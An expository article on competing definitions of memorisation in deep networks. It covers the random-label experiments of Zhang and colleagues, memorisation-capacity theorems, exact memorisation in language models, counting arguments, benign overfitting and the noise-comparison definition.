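# Does zero training error mean a deep network has memorised its training data? The competing definitions of memorisation

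## Training error, random labels and the origin of the question

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple operations, with adjustable numbers called weights that determine its output for a given input. During training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers and adjusts the weights step by step to bring the network's answers closer to the known ones. Large networks often end up getting every training example right. Researchers disagree on whether such a network has memorised its training data, and much of the disagreement is about what "memorised" means. Some use it to mean only that the network fits the data exactly. Others use it for a network that stores a record of particular examples, and they point out that a network with a good general rule could get the same examples right.

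The question took its present shape in 2016, when five researchers trained standard image networks on photographs with random labels. The networks fitted the random labels about as well as the real ones.

### Training a classifier

Most of the early evidence concerns classification, the task of assigning each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A common dataset is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small colour photographs, 32 pixels on each side, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Researchers normally train on 50,000 photographs and hold back the other 10,000. A classifier is any function that takes an image and returns one of the ten labels. The design of a network determines the form of the function, and each setting of the weights gives one classifier.

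Training begins with random weights. The training program runs the network on a small batch of images and computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs move away from the correct labels. It then calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly that way. This procedure, called stochastic gradient descent, repeats for each batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Training usually takes many epochs, so the program uses the same images with the same labels many times.

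The training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. For a classifier $h$ and a training set $S$ of $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$,

$$L_S(h) = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } h(x_i) \neq y_i}{n}.$$

The test error is the same share on new examples from the same source, examples that played no part in training. It estimates the probability $L_D(h)$ that the classifier mislabels a fresh example, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call the true risk. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. (Many papers write "generalization error" for this gap, and others use the same phrase for the test error, which causes some confusion.)

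Interpolation means fitting the training set exactly, with zero training error. The gap between an interpolating network's training and test error therefore equals its test error. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) observed in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that any theorem that bounds this gap must also bound the test error.

### The textbook claim

Statistics students have long learned to distrust a perfect fit. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a widely used textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, gives the standard statement that a model with zero training error has overfitted and "will typically generalize poorly" to new data. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, locates the sentence in section 7.2 of the 2009 edition. Hsu (2019), in *Predictive models from interpolation*, opened a talk with it as conventional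 wisdom in need of revision.

*Elements of statistical learning Ch. 7 notes* (Chuang, 2017) summarises the reasoning behind the sentence, which concerns model complexity. As a model becomes more flexible, its training error keeps falling and eventually reaches zero. Test error falls at first, because the model can fit more of the real structure in the data. It starts rising again at some intermediate point, before training error reaches zero, because the model has started to fit accidents of the particular sample.

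Statistical learning theory has a more exact version, which Sterkenburg and colleagues lay out. Take the whole set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers that a training procedure might return. If the set is limited enough, in a technical sense called capacity, then with a large enough training set it is very probable that

$$|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H} \text{ at once,}$$

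where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Training error is then a fair guide to test error. A set with unlimited capacity comes with no such guarantee. But a missing guarantee is no proof of failure, and Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical theorems do not say that a perfect fit from a rich set of classifiers must generalise poorly. So the textbook sentence is a rule of thumb that goes beyond the theorems.

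Curth analyses a setting in which the rule is close to strictly right. Suppose each answer is a number $y_i = f^*(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, a true value plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. An interpolating model returns $y_i$ at the input $x_i$, noise included. If somebody measures the same inputs again, with fresh noise $\varepsilon_i'$, the model is off by $\varepsilon_i' - \varepsilon_i$, and its expected squared error is $2\sigma^2$. A model that returned the true values would have an error of only $\sigma^2$. Unless the data have no noise, every interpolating model does equally badly here, whatever its size or design. Classical statistics often dealt with repeated inputs like these, but machine-learning researchers test on new inputs, where the error depends on what the model returns away from its training points. An interpolating model can match a noisy training answer in a narrow spike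 and stay smooth everywhere else.

The nearest-neighbour rule is an old method that interpolates by design. It keeps the entire training set and gives each new input the label of the closest stored example, so its training error is zero (barring identical inputs with different labels). Hsu cites a 1967 result by Cover and Hart that the rule's error on new data tends towards roughly twice the lowest error any classifier could reach. If that lowest error is small, nearest neighbour generalises well. Defining memorisation as the failure to generalise would then imply that nearest neighbour does not memorise, which seems wrong because it stores every training example.

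This is harder to follow because "overfitting" has more than one meaning. Curth uses it only for a fit that damages predictions, and calls any exact fit "interpolation". *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) uses "overfit" for any model with zero training error on noisy data, however well it predicts. Experiments can refute the textbook sentence if the word has Curth's meaning, but the 2025 paper's usage makes half of the sentence true by definition.

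Evidence against the claim had already been accumulating. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces awareness of the problem to work by Bartlett in 1996. In 2014 Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro reported that test error kept falling as they enlarged networks beyond the size needed for zero training error. The classical theory could still have held if training reached only a few well-behaved functions out of the enormous range that a network's design allows. The relevant quantity would then be the effective capacity, the set of functions that a given model and training procedure can reach on some dataset.

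### The randomisation test

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested the effective capacity of real networks. They trained a standard network twice, first on the real data and then on a copy with random labels. No relationship between inputs and labels in the copy carries over to new examples. If training could reach only simple functions, the second run should fail, or at least be much slower.

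They prepared the CIFAR-10 data in six ways:

- True labels: the dataset as it stands.
- Partly corrupted labels: with probability $p$, an image gets a label drawn at random from the ten classes. The draw sometimes lands on the correct class, so $p = 0.5$ leaves about 45% of the labels wrong.
- Random labels: every image gets a random label, and a photograph of a dog may carry the label "airplane". About one image in ten keeps its correct label by luck.
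- Shuffled pixels: one fixed rearrangement of the pixels, the same for all training and test images. The information survives, but neighbouring pixels no longer belong together.
- Random pixels: a different rearrangement for each image, which leaves only the image's stock of colours.
- Gaussian: pure noise in place of each image, with the mean and variance of the original dataset.

The random labels stay fixed during training, so an image wrongly labelled "airplane" keeps that label in every epoch and gradient descent has a consistent target.

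The networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two well-known image-recognition designs, and two fully connected networks with one and three hidden layers. The Inception model has 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image. Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate and other training settings they had used for the true labels, but for the runs on random data they switched off the usual regularisers, which are meant to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. The table gives their results without regularisers, in per cent.

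| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 100.0 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

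Inception has zero training error in both runs, but its generalisation gap is 14.25 percentage points with the true labels and 90.22 with random labels. In the random-label run, its test accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Two of the other networks don't quite fit the random labels perfectly. AlexNet misses about 90 of the 50,000 images and the smallest network about 330, so "zero training error" is a slight overstatement for those two, though this hardly affects the argument. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication with a short survey of later work, gives the same figures.

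Training on random labels was also fairly easy. The loss took longer to start falling than with true labels, but then the network converged quickly, and total training time grew only by a small constant factor. The loss started falling sooner on random pixels and Gaussian noise than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ from one another more than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes it easier to attach an arbitrary label to each.

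In the runs with partly corrupted labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, wrong labels included. Test error rose steadily with the corruption and reached 90%, the rate for random guessing, only as the labels became completely random. A network trained at an intermediate level of corruption reproduces thousands of wrong labels and still classifies new images better than chance, so fitting the noise does not stop it from learning the pattern in the rest of the data. Zhang and colleagues describe the fit to the noisy part as "brute-force", but they inferred this from the error curves and did not examine the workings of the networks.

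They repeated the test on the much larger ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A full-size Inception network, again without regularisers, fitted 95.20% of the random labels, against 99.53% of the true ones. Its test accuracy was 59.80% after training on true labels and 0.11% after training on random labels, where guessing gives 0.1%. The network still misclassified around 61,000 of the randomly labelled training images, so it did not interpolate them. Zhang and colleagues thought it would probably have reached 100% with some tuning, which they had deliberately not done.

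Regularisers mostly did not keep the networks from fitting noise. The ImageNet model still fitted 91.18% of the random labels with both weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, Inception and the fully connected networks fitted the random labels perfectly even with weight decay, but AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on them. On true labels the regularisers helped only modestly, with weight decay and random cropping of the images raising Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. Avoiding fitting noise is therefore not why these networks generalised, or at least the standard regularisers were not how they avoided it.

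### Capacity to memorise and actual memorisation

The paper won a best-paper award at ICLR 2017, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective written about ten years later, recalls an earlier mood of cautious optimism that theorists would find the sense in which trained networks are simple, and credits the randomisation test with ending it. (Its author admits that the title exaggerates.)

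The damage to theory is easiest to see in Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity. For two-class problems with labels $+1$ and $-1$ it is

$$R(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{\sigma} \; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n},$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all $2^n$ ways of giving the $n$ training inputs a label of $+1$ or $-1$. In words: label the training inputs arbitrarily, find the classifier in the set that agrees with those labels best, and average its agreement over every possible labelling. The randomisation test is nearly the same procedure, carried out with real networks. Since the networks matched the random labels, the measure should be close to its maximum of 1, and a limit on the generalisation gap derived from it is then too loose to exclude anything. Zhang and colleagues make a related point about uniform stability, which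 measures how much a training procedure's result can change when one example changes. It takes no account of the labels, so it has the same value in both runs and cannot explain why one gap is 14 points and the other 90. Theories that use more information about the data, such as how confidently the network separates the classes, escape this particular argument.

The test therefore showed that standard networks under standard training can fit arbitrary labels. They reach the same training error on random labels, where there is nothing to learn, as on real ones, so someone who knew only the training error could not tell which labels a network was trained on. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance.

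The random-label test does not show that networks memorise real data. The two runs start from the same design but end with different weights. Success on random labels shows that gradient descent can find weights that give the right answer for 50,000 unrelated cases, but not how the weights from the other run produce their answers. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the models are "in principle rich enough to memorize the training data", which is a statement about capacity. Later papers often shorten this to the claim that networks "memorize" random data, which makes it easy to start describing all interpolating networks in the same way. Krueger, Arpit and colleagues replied in 2017 that networks behave differently on noise and on real data.

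The accuracy figures narrow the possibilities a little. A lookup table that only recorded each training image with its label could do no better than guess on new images, so it would score about 10% on the CIFAR-10 test set. Inception scored 85.75% after training on true labels, so it must have learned something that carries over to new images. But it scored 100% on the training images, well above its score on new images from the same source, so it evidently got some of them right only because they were in the training set. Even on real data, then, something specific to individual examples probably contributed to the perfect fit, though the two averages can't show which images were involved or how the network stores the information.

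### Holding the label and holding the image

The word "memorisation" covers two different things a network might have stored about a training example. Label memorisation is storing the label of a particular example. Input memorisation is storing the example's content, such as its pixels or text. A lookup table stores both, which may be why discussions that compare networks to lookup tables tend not to separate them.

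Fitting random labels is strong evidence of label memorisation. No rule links a photograph of a dog to the randomly assigned label "airplane", so a network that returns the assigned label for tens of thousands of such images must store information about those assignments in its weights. No comparable argument exists for input memorisation, because the network only has to tell the training images apart to return their labels, and a small distinguishing detail in each may be enough.

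A label with ten possible values takes about 3.3 bits, so all 50,000 random labels take about 166,000 bits. The weights of the small Inception model, at 32 bits each, take about 53 million bits, some 300 times what the labels need. The training images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, take about 940 million bits at 8 bits per colour value, nearly 18 times the size of the weights. Photographs compress well, so this alone does not rule out a compressed copy. But Gaussian noise hardly compresses at all, and the network also reached zero training error on Gaussian inputs. In that run, the weights cannot have held a full copy of the training inputs, though they may have held fragments.

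The distinction is less clear for language models. They learn to predict the next word of a text, so their labels are words from the training text. A model that correctly predicted every next word in a passage could reproduce the passage from its opening words, whereas an image classifier that correctly labelled every training image might be unable to reproduce any of them.

Researchers now define memorisation in six main ways. The broadest definition counts any exact fit to the training data, so a network with zero training error has memorised its data by definition. The title of *Memorizing without overfitting* (2020), a paper on models that reach zero training error and still predict well, reflects that usage. Other researchers take the behaviour of networks on noise as the standard for memorisation and compare real data with it. Others follow a network through training, because it may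 fit its examples long before it predicts new ones well. Leave-one-out definitions are causal and measure how much the chance of a right answer on an example drops when the network is retrained without it. Work on privacy and copyright usually tests whether somebody can recover the training data from the model's outputs. Finally, some definitions measure, in bits, the information a model holds about specific training data beyond what general knowledge of the source would explain.

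## Memorisation defined as fitting the training set

Under the broadest definition, a network has memorised its training data if it fits the data exactly. The statistician Cosma Shalizi uses the word this way in the title of his reading list, *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data*. This definition is easy to apply, but it is a poor guide to what a network has stored, because some models fit their training data exactly and hold almost no information about it.

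### Designs that can fit any labels

Theorists often use "memorise" to describe a network's architecture. An architecture memorises $n$ given inputs if, for every possible labelling of them, some setting of the weights reproduces all $n$ labels. The weights can differ from one labelling to another.

Besides running the randomisation test, Zhang and colleagues proved that quite small networks have this property. Their network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. For an input $x$ made of $d$ numbers, the network computes

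$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\{\langle a, x \rangle - b_j,\, 0\},$$

where $\langle a, x \rangle$ is a weighted sum of the input's $d$ numbers. The vector $a$ holds $d$ weights, and the network also has $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$, which makes $2n + d$ in all. The theorem is that for any $n$ distinct inputs $z_1, \dots, z_n$ and any target values $y_1, \dots, y_n$, some choice of these weights gives $c(z_i) = y_i$ for every $i$. The proof is a recipe for finding them:

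1. Choose $a$ so that the numbers $x_i = \langle a, z_i \rangle$ all differ. Almost any $a$ will do, because the inputs are distinct. Each input, however many pixels it has, now corresponds to a point on a line. Number the points from left to right.
2. Place one threshold just before each point, so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$.
3. Unit $j$ outputs zero at every point to the left of $b_j$. At the first point only unit 1 is active, at the second only units 1 and 2, and so on.
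4. Set the output weights in order. Choose $w_1$ to get $y_1$ right, then $w_2$ to get $y_2$ right. Changing $w_2$ cannot disturb the first point, where unit 2 outputs zero. Continue to the last point.

For example, take points at 1, 2 and 3, thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and targets $1, -1, 1$. At the first point, unit 1 outputs 0.5, so $w_1 = 2$. At the second point, unit 1 contributes $1.5 \times 2 = 3$, so unit 2, which outputs 0.5, must contribute $-4$, giving $w_2 = -8$. At the third point, the first two units contribute $5 - 12 = -7$, so unit 3, which outputs 0.5, must contribute 8, giving $w_3 = 16$. The fourth step always works because unit $i$ has a positive output at point $i$, so some value of $w_i$ brings the total to the target.

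With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, $d$ is 2,352 and the construction needs 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has about 16 times that number, although the theorem is about a different design. An earlier construction by Livni and colleagues needed on the order of $nd$ weights. Zhang and colleagues also showed that a network with $k$ layers needs only about $n/k$ units in each.

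Later theorems use far fewer weights. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie showed in 2019 that about $\sqrt{n}$ units are enough in a network with two hidden layers, though the connections between them still amount to about $n$ weights. Park and colleagues reduced this to about $n^{2/3}$ weights in 2021. In 2022, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir reached about $\sqrt{n}$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, for inputs that are not too close together. This is the minimum, apart from such factors, because the number of points a ReLU network can memorise grows at most roughly as the square of its number of weights.

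The square root of 50,000 is only about 224. Vardi and colleagues also proved that a network with so few weights needs very high precision in each one to fit that many labels, because it has to store in the digits of each weight the information that a larger network could spread over more weights.

The capacity definition describes a network's design, so it applies equally to a network fully trained on CIFAR-10 and to one with random weights that gets nine images in ten wrong. It therefore can't be used to tell whether a particular network has memorised anything. The construction in the proof does produce something close to a lookup table, with one threshold and one output weight for each example and a vector $a$ that only tells the inputs apart. But nothing in particular would lead gradient descent to those weights when the labels follow a pattern.

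### Exact memorisation in language models

A definition for trained models comes from work on language. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give every token in their vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. Tirumala and colleagues introduced "exact memorisation" in 2022 to follow memorisation in very large language models during training. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey of the field, set out the formula. Let $C$ be a list of pairs $(s, y)$ from the training text, where $s$ is an incomplete passage and $y$ is the token that actually follows it. A model $f$ has memorised the pair if $y$ is its highest-scoring token, and its overall score is

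$$M(f) = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (s, y) \in C \text{ with } \arg\max f(s) = y}{|C|}.$$

With each next token treated as a label, $M(f)$ is one minus the training error. A score of 1 is interpolation under another name.

Wei and colleagues object that this is simply accuracy and has nothing to do with memorisation. For example, a model trained on thousands of other texts about France would give "Paris" the highest score after "The capital of France is", even if that sentence had never been in its training data. If the sentence happens to be in the training set, the formula still counts it as memorised. The formula does not depend on whether the model trained on the text, so one could compute $M(f)$ on a newspaper printed after training ended and get a score well above zero, even though the model could not have memorised that newspaper.

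The survey traces some of the confusion to papers that use "memorisation" as another word for learning or fitting. Wei and colleagues would keep the word for learning details specific to particular examples, and they call learning features common to the data "pattern learning". Either kind of learning can produce high accuracy on the training set.

The objection seems right for text that a reader could predict, but weaker for text that nobody could. Even someone with an excellent knowledge of English could not predict every next word of an unfamiliar novel, so a model that scored close to 1 on the whole novel would almost certainly have stored a good deal of it. (A score of exactly 1 may be impossible. If the same passage occurs twice in the training data with different continuations, a model that always gives the same answer to the same input cannot get both right.) A high score is therefore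 stronger evidence of memorisation when the answers are harder to predict.

### A counting argument

A very small model makes the point exact. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, where those above 0.37 are positive and the rest are negative. The model answers "positive" whenever $ax > b$, and its two adjustable parameters, $a$ and $b$, have 32 bits each. If we train it on 10,000 correctly labelled numbers, it reaches zero training error once its threshold lies between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. Its error on new numbers will be on the order of one in 10,000.

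This model is too small to have stored 10,000 labels. Two classes allow $2^{10{,}000}$ labellings of 10,000 points, but 64 bits can distinguish at most $2^{64}$ rules. On a given set of 10,000 points, a cut can produce only 20,000 different labellings, depending on where it falls and which side is positive, so the finished rule contains about 14 bits of information about the labels. A model can therefore reach zero training error without storing the labels.

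With random labels the same count gives the opposite answer. Any one setting of the 64 bits reproduces 10,000 coin flips with probability $2^{-10{,}000}$. The probability that at least one of the settings does so is at most

$$2^{64} \times 2^{-10{,}000} = 2^{-9{,}936}.$$

More generally, a model with $B$ bits of adjustable content can fit $n$ random two-class labels with probability at most $2^{B-n}$. A model that regularly fits random labels must therefore use at least about $n$ bits to store them.

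Roth (2026), in *Why don't machine learning research agents overfit?*, applies similar reasoning to AI agents that do machine-learning research. Roth reports that the strategies these agents learn compress into a few tokens, which leaves no space for memorising the benchmark, even though the agents can test against it repeatedly and might be expected to fit its peculiarities.

Counting arguments of this kind work only if whatever turns the bits into predictions is fixed before the labels are drawn. If a programmer had written the 10,000 labels into the software that reads the parameters, a single bit could be enough to produce them. Similarly, a short prompt could retrieve a benchmark's answers from a language model that had seen them in training. A short description is therefore convincing only if the software or model that interprets it does not already contain the data.

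The count is less conclusive for an ordinary deep network than for the threshold rule. The small Inception network has more than enough capacity to store all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, so the count cannot rule out that it did, even when the labels are true. Compressing the trained network could provide better evidence. If it still made no training errors at a size below the 166,000 bits that arbitrary labels need, it would have to be using some regularity in the data. Without such a result, its zero training error is compatible with a general rule, a complete record of the labels, or a mixture of the two.

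A network can both memorise and learn, even when the labels are random. Wei and colleagues describe work by Anagnostidis and colleagues (2023), who count any perfect fit to a randomly labelled dataset as memorisation and then use a nearest-neighbour rule to test how well the network's internal representation of the images separates the true classes. They call the memorisation "benign" if this representation separates the classes better than an untrained network's does. Networks that train on randomly labelled images with data augmentation (altered copies of the images, such as crops) can pass this test. The counting argument shows that such a network has stored its labels, but it has evidently also learned something useful about photographs.

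### Training error below the noise level

The fit-based definition is easiest to defend when labels fall between a perfect rule and pure chance, as real labels usually do. If 1,000 labels are flipped at random in the earlier example of 10,000 points with a true cut at 0.37, the true rule has a training error of 10%. A model with zero training error has to reproduce all 1,000 exceptions, which can't be worked out from the rule. There are about $2^{4{,}700}$ ways to choose the exceptions, so by the same count the model needs roughly 4,700 bits to specify them, more than the 64-bit threshold rule can hold.

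A similar test works when the answers are numbers. If each training answer is a true value plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, a model chosen without access to the noise has an expected squared error of at least $\sigma^2$ on the training answers, so a mean squared training error below $\sigma^2$ is a sign that the model has fitted some of the noise. The size of the shortfall matters, though. Ordinary linear regression with 20 weights and 1,000 examples has an expected training error of $0.98\sigma^2$, because even a simple fit adapts slightly to its sample, but nobody would say that such a model had memorised its data.

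*Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) defines memorisation by training error alone and asks whether good prediction requires a training error far below the noise variance. The setting is linear regression with more weights than examples. The $n$ training answers are $y = X\theta + w$, where $X$ holds $d$ features for each example, $\theta$ is the unknown vector of true weights and $w$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. In the simplest case the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The ratio $d/n$ tends to a constant $\gamma$ greater than 1, so an exact fit is always possible. The true weights are also random, each with variance $1/d$, so the noise-free answers have a variance of about 1. Training error is the mean squared difference from the noisy training answers. Prediction error is the mean squared difference from the noise-free answer on a new input.

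Cheng and colleagues then look for the lowest prediction error among models whose training error is at least some chosen value $\epsilon^2$. They find a threshold. Demanding a training error below it costs nothing, because the best predictor satisfies the demand anyway, but any model with a training error above it predicts worse than the best possible model. The threshold is

$$\epsilon_\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^4}{\sigma^2 + 1 - 1/\gamma} + o(\sigma^4),$$

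where the last term becomes negligible next to $\sigma^4$ as the noise shrinks. With twice as many features as examples and a noise variance of 0.01, it is about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the noise variance. So the best predictor has to fit the training answers much more closely than the noise would seem to justify. The result covers all models whose weights are a linear function of the training answers. With Gaussian noise and Gaussian true weights it covers essentially any method.

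The reason is that with so few examples the noise is impossible to separate from the signal. One can break the training answers into $n$ independent components, each the sum of a signal with some variance $s$ and noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The best estimate of the signal in a component is the observed value times $s/(s+\sigma^2)$, which leaves a fraction $\sigma^2/(s+\sigma^2)$ unfitted. Since the observed value has variance $s + \sigma^2$, the expected squared remainder is

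$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{s+\sigma^2}\right)^2 (s+\sigma^2) = \frac{\sigma^4}{s+\sigma^2}.$$

The threshold is the average of this quantity over all components. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, it is best to treat nearly the whole observation as signal, so most of the noise goes into the model too. With many examples per weight, the model could instead average out the noise, and its training error would stay close to $\sigma^2$.

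"Necessary" is a strong word for the result, because a model can avoid memorising and still predict almost as well. The formulas of Cheng and colleagues imply that the best model with a training error of $\epsilon^2$ has a prediction error at most $\epsilon^2/(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2$ above the minimum. In the example above, the minimum is about 0.51, because $n$ examples give no information about half of the $d$ directions in which the true weights could point. A model whose training error equals the noise variance of 0.01 need add no more than 0.0017 to that, though a standard method with the same training error may add more. An exact fit adds only about 0.0004. The theorem does establish that optimal prediction and memorisation, in this sense, go together in a very simple setting. Feldman had earlier proved something similar for classification, with a leave-one-out definition of memorisation.

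To apply the noise test to a real network, we have to know how noisy the labels are. Cheng and colleagues point out that the makers of benchmarks such as ImageNet often withheld examples on which human annotators disagreed, so the remaining labels have little noise. On a clean dataset, zero training error is barely below the noise level. If a network fits CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the test gives good evidence that it has stored any mislabelled images, but doesn't show whether it has stored the correctly labelled ones, which are the large majority.

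### How a model can fit noise and still predict well

A model can fit noisy training answers exactly and still predict about as well as the best possible model. Theorists call this benign overfitting, and linear regression again shows how it can happen.

Take 1,000 training examples. Each has one informative feature $u_i$ with variance 1, and the true answer is a fixed multiple of it, $\theta u_i$. The training answers $y_i$ add noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each example also has a million irrelevant features, random and individually tiny, which form a vector $v_i$ of length about 1. Random vectors in a million dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so every training example has a direction almost to itself. Many settings of the weights fit the 1,000 answers exactly. The one with the smallest total squared weight gives, to a good approximation, the prediction

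$$\hat{y}(x) = \hat{\theta}\, u + \sum_{i=1}^{1000} r_i \langle v_i, v \rangle, \qquad r_i = y_i - \hat{\theta} u_i,$$

for an input $x$ with informative feature $u$ and irrelevant features $v$. Here $\hat{\theta}$ is close to the ordinary regression estimate of $\theta$, and $r_i$ is whatever that estimate leaves unexplained in example $i$, which is mostly noise.

At training example $i$, the product $\langle v_i, v_i \rangle$ is about 1 and the other products are close to 0. The sum adds $r_i$ to the general rule, so the prediction is exactly $y_i$, including its noise. At a new input, all 1,000 products are small, typically around one thousandth in size, and have random signs, so the stored noise mostly cancels and adds only about $\sigma^2/1000$ to the squared error. The model therefore combines a good general rule with a stored correction for each training example.

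Bartlett and colleagues, in work that Cheng and colleagues summarise, proved that the smallest-weight exact fit reaches the optimal error in linear regression under certain conditions on the features. Roughly, the data must vary slightly in very many unimportant directions. With few such directions, fitting the noise makes predictions on new inputs worse. The nearest-neighbour rule is an intermediate case. If 10% of labels are flipped at random and neighbouring points belong to the same true class, the rule disagrees with a new label when exactly one of the two labels is flipped, which happens 18% of the time. The best possible rule would disagree 10% of the time. Noise also harmed Zhang and colleagues' networks, whose test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels, so their overfitting was tolerable but not benign.

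Many different weights can fit a training set exactly, and how well the model does on new data depends on which of them training produces. Zhang and colleagues explain which fit stochastic gradient descent finds in linear models. Each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain a weighted sum of the training inputs. Only one such sum fits all the training labels, and it is the exact fit with the smallest total squared weight. Other exact fits can do terribly on new data. For instance, one could choose weights that fit the training set and also fit random labels on the test set.

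They also fitted real images exactly, using kernel models, whose predictions are weighted sums of an input's similarity to every training example. Fitting one means solving a single system of equations with one unknown per example. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the exactly fitted model had a test error of 1.2%, or 0.6% after a standard wavelet transform of the images, and regularisation improved neither figure. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 46% with raw pixels and 17% with features from a random convolutional network, which regularisation lowered to 15%. Such a model stores every training input and a coefficient for each, yet still predicts well. Small weights only partly explain this, because the wavelet transform halved the MNIST error but raised the size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) from about 220 to 390.

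### Recht against equating interpolation with overfitting

Recht (2025), who co-developed the randomisation test, argues in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting* that the textbook warning against exact fits should be dropped altogether. The usual argument for the warning splits a model's expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains in the average prediction over many possible training sets, and variance is how much predictions change from one training set to another. Textbooks say that more complex models have less bias but more variance, so a model flexible enough to fit everything must be unstable. Recht accepts the decomposition, which is an algebraic identity, but denies that it implies a trade-off, because one term can be small without the other being large, and both could be zero.

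In another post Recht lists lessons from machine-learning courses that he considers terrible advice, and the first is that a model that perfectly interpolates its training data won't generalise. He recommends instead a procedure that he says has worked since 1962, which is to collect as much data as possible, split it into a training set and a test set, find as many models as possible that interpolate the training set, and keep the one with the lowest test error. Every candidate has zero training error, so training error cannot separate the good models from the bad ones. Recht admits that the procedure leaves the main puzzle unexplained, and writes that "there's still a lot of magic happening in step 3", the search for interpolating models.

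A reader on the forum Tildes, in a thread also titled *overfitting to theories of overfitting*, objected that somebody who keeps choosing models by their test error is in effect fitting the test set. Another reader answered by quoting another passage from Recht, who holds that overfitting in this way is incredibly hard in practice. He worries more about changes in the population, which can make a radiology model fail when, for example, a hospital replaces its X-ray machine. Other readers defended the trade-off as a rule of thumb for beginners, who tend to assume that a closer fit is always better. That is a reasonable defence of teaching the trade-off, but the kernel models and the Inception network both contradict the claim that interpolating models must generalise badly.

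Recht's argument is about prediction and doesn't settle what a model stores. A model can fit its training set exactly, predict well and still hold a separate correction for every training example, as the regression with a million irrelevant features does. Zhang and colleagues, including Recht, expected something like this of deep networks in their 2016 paper. They thought it likely that learning in the traditional sense still took place, but that it was "deeply intertwined with massive memorization".

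## Memorisation defined as what networks do on noise

Training error alone cannot show whether a network has stored its data, so Krueger, Ballas and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*, defined memorisation as how a network behaves while training on pure noise, which has no rule to find. On this definition, a network trained on real data memorises only to the extent that it behaves the same way during training. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison with many more experiments.

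The definition is operational, meaning it gives researchers something to measure without stating what memorisation is. It rests on an intuitive idea of "brute-force" memorisation, which ignores patterns shared between examples. The content of the examples is irrelevant to such a method, so it should treat photographs and noise alike. If networks train differently on the two, they can't be using brute force alone on the photographs.

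Arpit and colleagues used random labels and images of Gaussian noise, two kinds of noise from the randomisation test. Their standard networks were a fully connected one with two hidden layers of 4,096 units for MNIST and a small AlexNet-style one for CIFAR-10.

### Effective capacity

The theorems about fitting any labels concern a network's representational capacity, the set of functions that some setting of its weights can express. Effective capacity covers only the functions that training can reach. Arpit and colleagues define it for a learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ as

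$$EC(\mathcal{A}) = \{h \mid h \in \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}) \text{ for some dataset } \mathcal{D}\}.$$

The algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ includes the training procedure as well as the model, for example "train this design for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01". $\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$ is a set of functions because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so repeated runs on the same dataset give different functions. Training for only one epoch would shrink the effective capacity without changing the design.

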